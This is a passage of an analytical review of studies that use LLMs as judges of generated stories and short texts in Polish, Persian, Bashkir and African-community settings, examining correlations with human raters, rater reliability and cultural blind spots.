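For English grammar, the correlation is 0.557, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.40 to 0.68. Second-language readers alone evidently do not make a correlation negative.

The English stories had an advantage because they came from a mix of two methods, which can raise the correlation if one method produces better stories. Half came from constrained beam search, an older method that forces the required words into the text and often produces ungrammatical sentences. The raters gave these stories an average of 3.56 for grammar and the others 4.08. Judging by the reported p-value, that gap accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in the human ratings, so it can have contributed at most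 √0.06, or 0.24, to the correlation of 0.557. For coherence, the averages were almost equal, at 3.96 and 3.92, so mixing the methods can't have raised the correlation much. But the Spearman values for grammar and coherence are much lower than the Pearson values, which suggests that a few very good or very bad stories raised the Pearson values.

The correlation of −0.149 for Polish coherence could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.41 to 0.14. The Polish raters' scores are also doubtful. To catch careless raters, Kamzela and colleagues included a story with its paragraphs in the wrong order and many deliberate grammatical errors. The English raters gave it an average of 1.90 for coherence and the Chinese raters 2.20, but the Polish raters gave it 3.60, only slightly below their average of 3.92 for the real stories. Kamzela and colleagues say they rejected raters who scored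 this story above 3. Either the Polish average includes raters they rejected, or they did not apply the rule strictly.

They argue that fluent second-language readers can judge grammar reliably and know what learners need. That is reasonable for judging whether a learner would enjoy a story, but less convincing for Polish grammar, which has many case and verb endings. In one sample story, which had to include the Polish verb for "to narrow", the heroes escape an attack by narrowing the attacker's field of vision. A native reader would find this absurd, but a second-language reader might take it for an unfamiliar idiom. No native speakers rated the stories, so the study can't show how much this matters.

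Because each story has only one rating, the correlation between human raters also can't be computed, so there is no way to tell how well a perfect judge could have done. A story's score depends partly on whether its rater was strict or lenient. Subtracting each rater's average before computing the correlation would remove that source of error.

The order of the languages is consistent with a shortage of training data, but the Polish coherence ratings are too unreliable to support that explanation. The Chinese grammar ratings averaged 4.68 out of 5, which left little variation to detect. GPT-4o reached correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 on Chinese stories written by three small models of uneven ability, whereas a single large model wrote all the Chinese stories here.

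### Gemini as a judge of Persian stories

In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026) asked models to write children's stories that convey the moral of a Persian proverb, which is harder than writing a fluent story. The study has several ratings per story. One proverb, literally "With a new sleeve, eat the rice", is a cynical remark about people who value clothes over character. For this proverb, GPT-4.1 wrote a pleasant story about a poorly dressed mouse, with the moral that character matters more than clothes.

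To choose a judge, Habibzadeh and colleagues had three graduate students in computer engineering rate 80 stories from 1 to 5 on relatedness to the proverb, creativity, fluency, suitability for children and overall quality. People had written 40 of the stories, and GPT-4.1 had written the other 40 as continuations of human openings. Eight candidate models then scored the same stories, and the researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

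The first three columns of figures below come from the study. They use a form of ICC that estimates the reliability of the raters' average score and ignores differences in score level between raters. The last two columns are estimates of the third column's values if the fourth rater had been, respectively, another equally good human or a source of random scores with the same spread.

| Criterion | Three humans | Gemini and the human average | Three humans plus Gemini | Three humans plus a fourth | Three humans plus random scores |
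|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Creativity | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Fluency | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Suitability for children | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Habibzadeh and colleagues cite the values of 0.87 for relatedness and 0.83 for overall quality as evidence of strong agreement between Gemini and people. But these values measure agreement among four raters, three of whom are human, and they would stay fairly high even if the judge's scores were useless. For example, the agreement between the smallest candidate, Gemma 3 4B, and the human average on overall quality was −0.05, yet the value for Gemma and the three humans together was 0.64, almost exactly what random scores in place of Gemma's would give.

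The comparison with the human average is more informative, although it also measures the reliability of two sets of scores combined. *Better Together*, a study of how consistently assessors grade intelligence reports, notes that this form of ICC is always higher than the single-rater form. If Gemini's scores and the human averages had equal spreads, the corresponding Pearson correlations would be about 0.59 for relatedness, 0.56 for overall quality and 0.27 for fluency. They would be somewhat higher if the spreads were unequal.

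Gemini came closest to replacing a human rater on fluency. Adding it to the three human raters raised the group's reliability from 0.48 to 0.53, compared with an estimated 0.55 for adding a fourth person. This result is not impressive, because the humans agreed little with each other. Their reliability of 0.48 implies that any two of them correlated at only about 0.24. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same problem in judging descriptions of computer code, where pooling the ratings of people who disagreed often made judges appear to match or surpass humans.

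### Choosing a judge and reporting its agreement

Habibzadeh and colleagues used the same 80 stories to choose Gemini as the judge and to report how well it agreed with people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing a score threshold and reporting its performance on the same small set gives optimistic results. The same applies to choosing a judge, because the winner's lead may be partly due to chance.

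Gemini's lead was small on most criteria. With each judge as the fourth rater, Gemini scored 0.53 on fluency to GPT-4o's 0.52, and both scored 0.83 on overall quality. Its only clear lead was on suitability for children, where it was 0.05 ahead of the next candidates. GPT-5 did better than Gemini on relatedness, and GPT-4o did better on creativity.

Choosing the judge on the same data could have inflated its correlations by roughly 0.08, though probably by less. With 80 stories, a correlation near 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.08. If four candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would on average appear about 0.08 better than it was. But all the candidates were tested on the same stories and human ratings, so they shared some of the error, which reduces the inflation. The 0.87 for relatedness is even less likely to be inflated by the choice, because Gemini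 was not the best candidate on that criterion. Counting the judge as a fourth rater made a much bigger difference than choosing it on the same data.

In another test, on new stories, Gemma 3 27B revised its own drafts, and the same three students compared 40 pairs of original and revised versions. By majority vote, they preferred the revision in 26 pairs. Habibzadeh and colleagues correlated these preferences with the changes in Gemini's scores. The correlations ranged from −0.04 for fluency to 0.24 for creativity, and every confidence interval included zero.

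These correlations are far lower than those from the original 80 stories, but the test was also harder, because two drafts of one story usually differ much less than two stories by different writers. The students were unanimous on only 15 of the 40 pairs, and about 12 would be expected by chance, given how often each student chose the revision. Any judge would have a low correlation with ratings that inconsistent.

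### Short literary texts in Persian

Another Persian project is a better test of choosing a judge this way, because new raters later scored the same texts. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two human raters and chose Claude. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from five native speakers and tested Claude against six other models, though not GPT-4o. Claude was again the best judge overall on the three more structured criteria (originality, elaboration and what the study calls fluency), so its earlier success was probably not just luck.

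The 200 texts are mostly single sentences about love, longing, friendship, hope or despair, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Half came from Persian websites and half from GPT-3.5. The raters scored each text from 1 to 3 on six qualities. "Fluency" here means the number of distinct ideas in a text, as is traditional in creativity testing, and has little to do with grammar.

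The table gives the reliability of the five raters' average and the average Spearman correlation of the seven judges with it.

| Criterion | Human reliability | Judges, human-written texts | Judges, machine-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Number of ideas | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Emotion | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Overall creativity | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
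| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The human ratings of originality and attractiveness were equally reliable, and would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.63 on either. The LLM judges averaged 0.40 on originality but only 0.07 on attractiveness, a difference that disagreement among the raters can't explain. The judges seem to have been able to recognise unusual phrases, but not to predict which phrases Persian readers would find beautiful.

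Agreement was lower on the machine-written texts than on the human ones, mainly for emotion and overall creativity. This may be because the machine-written texts resembled one another more. In the texts about hope, GPT-3.5 used "heart" 16 times and "light" seven times, while neither word was among the five most frequent in the human texts. If most of the machine-written texts express the same mild feeling through the same images, a judge has little difference in emotion to detect. Modarres and colleagues don't report how widely the ratings varied, so this is a guess.

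Modarres and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompt while keeping the criteria the same. The baseline asked about one quality at a time. When the same judge answered all the questions together, its new scores correlated with its original ones at 0.67 for originality, 0.60 for number of ideas and 0.54 for elaboration. Paraphrasing the questions gave correlations of 0.64, 0.33 and 0.36. They don't report how the new scores compared with the human ratings. Two quite different sets of scores could correlate equally well with human ratings, but a ranking based on only one version of the prompt depends heavily on its wording.

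More elaborate procedures did not consistently help. Modarres and colleagues tried adding scored examples to the prompt, taking a majority vote among three judges, and letting judges debate their scores. None of these raised the correlation for attractiveness above 0.18. Asking which of two texts was better gave a correlation of 0.34 for attractiveness when Claude was the judge, but this method was less reliable overall.

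The number of different content words in a text matched human ratings of elaboration better than any of the LLM judging methods in the study's summary tables, with a correlation of 0.67. It did significantly better than Claude on the human-written texts. The raters evidently treated elaboration as something close to length.

### When fluency ratings become a matter of taste

Habibzadeh and colleagues attribute the low human agreement on fluency to how few grammatical errors modern models make. Raters can no longer judge fluency by counting mistakes, so they choose between correct sentences based on personal preferences in style. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), a paper on text simplification, likewise argues that fluency scores have become less informative because the best models rarely write badly.

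The premise is true of GPT-4.1's Persian but not of every model's in the proverb study. With the simplest prompt, Gemini's average fluency score was 4.64 for GPT-4.1's stories, 3.70 for Gemma 3 12B's and 2.65 for Mistral Small 3.2's. None of the 80 stories that the students rated were by the two weaker models. Including some would have given the students obvious errors to agree about, and would probably have raised their agreement above 0.48.

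The ratings in Tourajmehr and colleagues' study are a better test of the explanation, because the same two people answered the same questions about two kinds of text. Unlike the later study, theirs defined fluency as correct grammar and natural Persian. The ICC between the two raters was 0.78 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.42 on the human-written ones. Claude's agreement with the human average was also lower on the human-written texts, at 0.39 compared with 0.69 on GPT-3.5's. GPT-4.1 later produced noticeably more fluent Persian than GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5's texts probably contained more mistakes for the raters to notice.

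GPT-4o's intraclass correlation (ICC) with human raters for fluency fell from 0.63 to −0.26. This appears to be a second case in which GPT-4o's fluency scores tended to fall as people's rose, this time for Persian texts written by people. The usual two-way forms of ICC are negative only when two sets of scores tend to move in opposite directions, but a one-way ICC can also be negative because one rater scores consistently higher. Tourajmehr and colleagues don't say which form they used, though they describe the result as a negative correlation.

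A difference in taste could produce such a reversal. For example, one text in the collection ends in a colloquial verb form that a strict judge might mark down but a Persian reader might enjoy. GPT-4o also tended to score the machine-written texts higher than the human-written ones, but that tendency can't explain a reversal among the human-written texts alone.

Whether LLM judges agree with people more on fluency or on content also depends on how many errors the texts contain. In the proverb study, where nearly all the rated stories were well written, Gemini agreed with people least on fluency. In SRS-Stories, grammar had the highest Pearson correlation of the three criteria in English, where half the stories came from an error-prone method, and the lowest in Chinese, where the human ratings were close to the maximum. Polish fits this pattern less well, because grammar had the highest correlation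 there too, but it was only 0.212. The later study of short Persian texts isn't comparable, because its fluency scores are based on the number of ideas.

However, low agreement on nearly perfect text does not prove that raters have different tastes. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026), raters gave generated sentences an average of 4.53 out of 5 for fluency, and any two raters were within a point of each other 97.7 per cent of the time. The scores varied so little that the study did not report a correlation. Raters like these may agree that everything is good and choose between a 4 and a 5 almost at random.

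Stable preferences among the raters could explain a negative correlation like GPT-4o's on the Egyptian stories, while random choices would produce one only by chance. Asking the raters to score the same texts again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two, because a person with stable preferences should give similar scores both times. Neither the Persian studies nor Tonga and colleagues report such a test.

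## Stories about five African communities

When an LLM judge disagrees with native readers about a story in their language, it may have misread the text or know too little about the culture. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) nearly separates these explanations by using stories about five African communities generated in English or Portuguese, so the judges did not have to read an African language. The correlation between the judges' scores and community members' scores still ranged from 0.26 to 0.89, and it varied much more by community than by judge.

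### The stories, the raters and the judges

The stories are about the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Luo and the Kikuyu of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa, and the Xichangana community around Maputo in Mozambique. The Xichangana stories are in Portuguese and the others are in English, because people in these places commonly use those languages for formal writing. Some local words remain, such as the names of dishes.

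Each of the 199 stories has four short paragraphs, each with a picture. The narrator has type 2 diabetes and faces an everyday question, such as whether traditional foods are still allowed or how to exercise without a gym. GPT-4.1 invented 40 narrators for each community, choosing details such as region, religion and name one after another so that they would fit together. Seven models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-4.1, wrote the stories. Each story was based on about half of the narrator's details, all of them, or all of them plus information from a web search.

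Nineteen community members, whom Ochieng and colleagues call culture representatives, scored the stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural alignment. Cultural alignment is close to cultural relevance but also covers the pictures. A score of 21 to 40 means a story has some cultural details but uses them weakly or generically, and 61 to 80 means most details fit the community. The raters first practised on 20 stories and discussed their disagreements. They highlighted the phrases and parts of pictures that influenced them and marked whether each was connected to their community.

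The judges were GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 (9 and 122 billion parameters). Ochieng and colleagues prompted them to quote every cultural detail they found, compare each paragraph with its picture, and then give a score. The researchers averaged three runs of each judge and gave the judges no examples of stories that community members had scored.

### Agreement in each community

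The table reports rater agreement as the absolute-agreement ICC, first for a single rater and then for the average of all raters. The last two columns give the range across the five judges.

| Community | Raters | Agreement, one rater | Agreement, average | Judge–human r | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
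| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

All five judges ordered the Luo stories much as the raters did, even though Luo is a low-resource language. The correlations were lowest for the AmaXhosa stories, although isiXhosa, the language of the AmaXhosa, is an official language of South Africa and probably has more text available than Luo. A shortage of text in a language therefore does not always lead to poor agreement, but it could still matter, because it often goes with a shortage of text about the people who speak it.

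English stories about a distant culture are not inherently hard to judge either. GPT-4o's correlation with raters on cultural relevance averaged 0.4 for the English stories Tonga and colleagues collected, about half what the newer judges reached on the Luo stories. Better judges may explain part of the gap. The Luo stories may also have varied more in quality, which would make them easier to rank, but Ochieng and colleagues report the spread of human scores only for Xichangana.

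The choice of judge mattered little. Within each community, the judges' correlations differed by at most 0.14, while the average across the five judges ranged from 0.31 for AmaXhosa to 0.87 for Luo. The smallest judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, had the highest correlation of the five on the AmaXhosa stories and the lowest on the Xichangana stories.

### The AmaXhosa stories

With 40 stories, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.3 runs from −0.01 to 0.56. This excludes correlations as high as those for the Luo and Hausa stories, and strongly negative ones like the −0.6 for English stories about Egypt. The interval includes zero and most of the correlations for Kikuyu and Xichangana, so the AmaXhosa stories may not have been harder to judge than those two sets.

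None of the AmaXhosa correlations was significant after Ochieng and colleagues corrected for 25 comparisons, but the judges' scores may still have been related to the raters'. With 40 stories, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant after the correction, and a judge whose true correlation was 0.4 would fall short of that about seven times in ten.

Noisy ratings are a poor explanation for the low correlations. The two AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as well as the Luo and Kikuyu raters did. With a reliability of 0.77 for their average rating, a perfect judge could still reach a correlation of about 0.88. Noise alone would limit a perfect judge to 0.31 only if the reliability were about 0.10.

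The pictures could have caused some of the disagreement. The AmaXhosa raters marked 43 per cent of the picture details they highlighted as not connected to their community, compared with 21 per cent of the phrases. But the Hausa raters had a similar gap, at 34 and 15 per cent, and the judges agreed well with them.

Two explanations seem more likely. All five judges may lack the same knowledge of AmaXhosa life, which would explain why models from four different developers did similarly badly. Alternatively, the two raters, both women aged 25 to 29, may have shared standards that other AmaXhosa readers would not apply. High agreement between two similar people shows that their scores are consistent, but not that those scores represent the community. Ratings of the same 40 stories from older people and from men would help distinguish between these explanations.

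### The Xichangana stories

The judges' rankings agreed with the raters' somewhat more on the Xichangana stories than on the AmaXhosa ones, but their Xichangana scores were far higher than the raters'. GPT-5.5 shows the contrast most clearly. Its correlation with the raters was only 0.28 on the AmaXhosa stories, though its average score matched theirs to the nearest point. On the Xichangana stories, its correlation was 0.51, but its average was 36 points higher than theirs. Subtracting 36 from every Xichangana score would correct the average, but shifting all the AmaXhosa scores by a constant would not improve their correlation.

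The Xichangana raters' scores were closer than their agreement of 0.33 suggests. The scores averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of only 4.5, so nearly every story fell near the bottom of the scale. Together, these figures imply that one rater's score typically differed from a story's underlying score by only four or five points out of 100. The raters agreed that the stories were poor but not on which were slightly better. The narrow range also lowers the judges' correlations. If the stories had differed twice as much and the judges' errors had stayed the same size, the average Xichangana correlation of 0.47 would have been about 0.73, the average for Hausa.

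Adding each judge's score bias to the human average gives the judge's own average. The table shows these averages to the nearest point.

| Community | Raters | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 122B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 76 | 61 | 60 | 69 | 73 | 74 |
| Luo | 66 | 62 | 60 | 67 | 72 | 70 |
| AmaXhosa | 63 | 63 | 62 | 67 | 78 | 75 |
| Hausa | 57 | 60 | 58 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
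| Xichangana | 25 | 61 | 63 | 69 | 70 | 70 |

The human raters' average scores vary by more than 50 points across communities, but GPT-5.5's vary by only about two, all between 60 and 63. The judges scored the Xichangana stories too high and the Kikuyu stories too low largely because their averages hardly changed from one community to another, while the raters' did.

The wording of the rubric may have contributed. Ochieng and colleagues describe the judges' rubric as the same as the raters', but the two differ in the upper bands. For a score of 61 to 80, the raters' criterion is that most cultural details fit the community. In the judges' version, the details must be "thoughtfully included and question-aligned", and a score above 80 requires full relevance to the question. A story that gives sensible advice about diabetes could therefore earn a high score from a judge even if its setting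 felt foreign to people in Maputo. Having the judges rescore the stories with the raters' wording would test this.

The groups of raters also seem to have used the scale differently. Counting phrases and pictures together, the Xichangana raters marked 31 per cent of the details they highlighted as not connected to their community. The AmaXhosa raters marked 32 per cent, yet gave their stories an average of 63. Perhaps the mistakes in the Xichangana stories were more serious, or perhaps those raters were stricter. No one rated stories from both communities, so it is unclear how much of the 36 to 45 point gap comes from generous judges and how much from strict raters.

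The communities also differed in language, since only the Xichangana stories were in Portuguese. Ochieng and colleagues caution against reading the community averages as a measure of how hard each culture is to represent. An English version of the same stories would show whether the judges overrated the portrayal of Xichangana life or failed to detect that the Portuguese sounded foreign.

### What the raters objected to

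Ochieng and colleagues held 15 focus groups, three for each community, in which the raters explained their scores. The researchers used about 30 hours of discussion to identify eight ways a story can fail to fit a community.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A detail from another community replaces a local one | Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories |
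| Hallucination | The model invents a practice or gives a real term the wrong meaning | Umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, described as food |
| Norm violation | Someone behaves in a way the community finds disrespectful or wrong | A patient wears a hat to a medical appointment in Mozambique |
| Register conflation | The story uses the wrong dialect, tone or form of address | Brazilian grammar in a Xichangana story |
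| Forced insertion | A correct detail has no real connection to the rest of the story | One Kikuyu name among details from other cultures |
| Omission | The story has few local details | An AmaXhosa story that "anybody from any culture could narrate" |
| Cross-modal inconsistency | The text and picture conflict | The picture shows a different setting from the text |
| Stereotyping | The story or picture relies on narrow, repeated images | The same visual clichés recur across stories |

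Ochieng and colleagues don't report which of these problems the judges detected, so the examples can only suggest why the scores differed. Describing umxhentso, a dance, as food is the most straightforward mistake, since a dictionary would reveal it, and one of the AmaXhosa raters said no human storyteller would make it. But a judge that didn't recognize the word could treat it as the name of a local dish and raise the score for an authentic detail.

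The Portuguese example is subtler because the sentences are grammatical. A Xichangana rater complained that the stories used the gerund a great deal, as Brazilians do. For "I am eating", Brazilians usually say *estou comendo*, while standard European Portuguese has *estou a comer*. An LLM judge could find *estou comendo* fluent without considering where the narrator lives. If all the stories used Brazilian grammar, raters could score them all lower, which would add to the score bias but hardly affect the correlation.

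The mistake with the patient's hat is even harder to catch. Hats and clinics are both ordinary in a story about Mozambique, but according to one rater, wearing a hat to a medical appointment shows a lack of respect. To catch this, a judge needs knowledge of the custom and has to apply it to a passage that is mainly about blood sugar.

Models often make cultural mistakes in stories even when they can answer questions about the same details correctly. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had 108 people from 71 regions of India mark cultural mistakes in 540 stories by six models. The annotators found mistakes in 88 per cent of the stories. When the researchers turned these mistakes into questions, the models answered 76.9 per cent correctly in English. An LLM judge might likewise answer correctly when asked whether umxhentso is a dance, yet overlook a mistake about it while scoring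 a whole story.

*JuICE* (2026) tests more directly what judges overlook. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 texts, including stories, creative ideas and practical advice. Two models also proposed errors, but an error counted only if the human validators agreed on it. Ten newer or different models then searched the same texts for errors, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, which Ochieng and colleagues also used as judges.

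No judge found more than 48 per cent of the errors that people identified. The table shows how often six of the best judges found each kind of error, including errors that models proposed.

| Kind of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 36 to 72 per cent |
| False statements about a culture | 38 to 69 per cent |
| Wrong associations or emotional meaning | 25 to 55 per cent |
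| Details too broad or too narrow for the culture | 28 to 47 per cent |
| Missing cultural context | 19 to 31 per cent |

By this measure, judges should notice a dance described as food more often than they notice a story with almost no local details. In an Indonesian example from *JuICE*, similar to the hat in the clinic, a story mentions jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. A fact-check would not catch the problem because nothing in the sentence is false.

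When the researchers added definitions and examples of each kind of error to Gemma 4's instructions, the share of errors it found rose from 34 to 39 per cent, but the share of its reported errors that were genuine fell from 60 to 52 per cent. Giving it only examples of plain mistakes did not help it find the subtler ones.

A judge can rank stories much as the raters do without noticing the same details. Ochieng and colleagues compared the phrases that the judges quoted with those the raters had highlighted as connected to their community. Two phrases matched if they shared more than half of the shorter one's words and had the same category, such as food or clothing. The overlap was 0.23 for Luo and 0.28 for Xichangana, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and extra phrases. The judges' rankings were far closer to the raters' for Luo than for Xichangana,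 even though their quotations matched slightly less well. A judge's quotations therefore can't be used to tell whether its scores are trustworthy.

### Overrated cultural relevance

The judges in the African study overrated one community's stories and underrated another's. *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) found a more consistent bias in two much smaller judges. Seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters rewrote American maths problems for Indian readers. The two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, scored the results for cultural relevance from 0 to 5. Five people from different Indian states, who had all lived there for at least 20 years, rated 50 of each model's rewritten problems.

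| Model that rewrote the problems | Five raters | Llama as judge | Mistral as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.53 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.32 | 3.07 | 3.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.24 | 3.56 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.98 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.93 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.21 |

Both judges scored every model higher than the human raters did on average, by 0.50 to 2.46 points. The gap was largest for the weakest model. Human raters gave it an average of 0.75, which lies between no adaptation and a nonsensical one. Mistral gave it 3.21, which corresponds to a problem with Indian names and some suitable changes to the setting.

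Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the judges give too much credit for superficial changes, especially Indian names. In one problem, Billy sells DVDs on a Tuesday. Llama 3.1 turned him into Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali. The name and festival are Indian, but selling CDs has no particular connection with Diwali. In another, contestants eat fruit roll-ups, a snack that comes in a roll. Llama replaced them with jam-filled parathas, a kind of flatbread, but kept the instruction to unroll them. A judge that checked only for Indian names and foods would accept both adaptations.

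This explanation is plausible, but Sahoo and colleagues did not test it. They could do so by having the judges score problems in which only the names had changed, which should get a 2 under the rubric. The judges and the human raters also scored slightly different sets of problems. An average of 50 whole-number scores must be a multiple of 0.02, and many of the judges' published averages are not, so they must cover more than the 50 problems that people rated. Because those 50 were a random sample, this difference could shift the gaps a little but could hardly create a two-point gap.

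Mistral's averages barely vary, like GPT-5.5's in the African study. They range from 3.17 to 3.35, while the human averages range from 0.75 to 2.68. Llama's averages vary more and correlate with the human ones at 0.66, but the correlation falls to −0.22 without the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Six averages are too few to show that the correlation is really negative, but there is no sign that Llama could tell the better models apart.

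These judges are small and old, and the texts are maths problems, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would score stories. A newer study with a larger judge, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between judging language and judging culture. Models explained customs and proverbs of the Igbo people of Nigeria, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and an Igbo linguist scored 1,238 answers from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.833 for linguistic quality but below 0.115 for cultural accuracy, where Gemini was far too generous.

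When Gemini answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26 per cent of its explanations fully correct, so it may have lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong one. But the two kappas are not a fair comparison of its abilities, because differences in linguistic quality were easier to see than differences in cultural accuracy. Several models produced broken or repetitive text when prompted in Igbo, while almost every answer scored near zero for cultural accuracy. The linguist was the only human rater, so Uzor and colleagues could not measure how closely a second Igbo speaker would have agreed.

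Judges don't always overrate cultural relevance. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two judges decided whether answers matched a documented cultural norm, and the judges were stricter than people in about 86 per cent of the disagreements. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* used more detailed grading, with criteria that experts wrote for each prompt, and its four lenient judges scored answers only 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points too high. Both results suggest that judges are less generous when given a norm or criteria to check against, although neither study compared the same judge with and without them.

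LLM judges and human raters can also agree closely on the order of answers for cultural criteria. *CURE* (2025) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between a judge and three trained annotators over 400 answers by ten models. The annotators agreed fairly well with one another (alphas of 0.65 to 0.79). When the judge and the annotators disagreed strongly, the most common reason was a distinction between subgroups of a culture. The AmaXhosa stories required such distinctions, since a reader had to know which foods and manners belonged to the AmaXhosa and which to their neighbours.

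## Texts in Bashkir, Estonian and African languages

The stories about five African communities were in English or Portuguese, so unfamiliarity with the language could not explain the LLM judges' mistakes. For Yorùbá or Bashkir, a judge may have been trained on very little text in the language. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) counts the documents in two large collections of web text that developers use to train language models. One collection has 1.8 billion documents in English, while some African languages have less than 0.01 per cent as many.

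Models also break words in such languages into smaller pieces. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, found that an English word took about 1.3 tokens on average in every model they tested, while a Bashkir word took between 2.9 and 7.8. A judge that reads a word as five rarely seen fragments may find it hard to tell whether the word's ending is correct.

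If a shortage of training data were enough to reverse a judge–human correlation, texts in these languages are where the reversals should appear.

### Three judges of Bashkir

Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken in Bashkortostan, a republic in Russia. It is written in Cyrillic and builds words from strings of suffixes. Arabov and Khaybullina trained six models to write it. Three were small versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The others were Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, and YandexGPT-5-Lite, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex.

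Three native speakers scored 100 of the resulting texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and "language correctness", which is roughly whether the text was proper Bashkir. Three open LLM judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained mainly on Russian and English, scored the texts on the same criteria. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the average scores of the judges and the native speakers, with approximate intervals.

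| Criterion | Native speakers' agreement (alpha) | Judge–human correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.77 | 0.462 | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.69 | 0.334 | 0.15 to 0.50 |
| Language correctness | 0.77 | 0.162 | −0.04 to 0.35 |

The correlation for language correctness is not significantly different from zero, and random error in the human ratings can't explain the low value. The native speakers agreed with each other as closely on language correctness as on grammar. The average of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.9, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.95.

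A narrow range of quality can't explain the low correlation on language correctness either. The native speakers' average scores for the six writer models spanned 2.1 points on language correctness, 1.8 on grammar and 1.9 on coherence. Language correctness had the widest range but the lowest correlation, the reverse of the pattern in the English stories about Egypt.

That leaves the judges' weak Bashkir as the most likely cause. If a model wrote the Tatar word for "girl", *кыз*, instead of the Bashkir *ҡыҙ*, a native speaker would see the mistake immediately, but a judge trained mainly on Russian and English could easily accept it. Such a judge would have less trouble detecting a sentence that repeats itself or breaks off halfway, which may be why the correlation was higher for grammar.

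The uneven quality of the six writers, which accounts for about half of the variation in the native speakers' grammar scores, probably helped too.

The correlations for grammar and coherence are not unusually low for judges of this size. One of the three judges was M-Prometheus 7B, whose 14-billion-parameter version reached correlations of only 0.24 to 0.33 with human raters on English retellings of five-sentence stories in the study by Liu and colleagues. The texts are too different for a close comparison, but small judges can evidently do as poorly in English as these did on Bashkir coherence. Arabov and Khaybullina didn't test a large judge, which might know Bashkir much better.

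### A compressed scale

The judges' average scores for the six writers, over all three criteria, ran from 1.89 to 2.89. The native speakers' ran from 1.16 to 3.82, a range 2.7 times as wide. The ratio was smallest for grammar, at 2.3, and largest for language correctness, at 4.2.

| Writer model | Language correctness, native speakers | Language correctness, judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
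| YandexGPT-5-Lite | 3.82 | 2.56 | −1.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.24 | 2.58 | −0.66 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.04 | 2.36 | −0.68 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.39 | 2.56 | +0.17 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.33 | 2.66 | +0.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.70 | 2.16 | +0.46 |

The judges scored the best writers too low and the worst too high. Their score bias averages only −0.27 over the six because errors of more than a point partly cancel out.

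This kind of compression would be expected from a judge that can't tell good text from bad. When someone can hardly read a text and has to guess its score, guessing near the middle of the scale gives the smallest average error.

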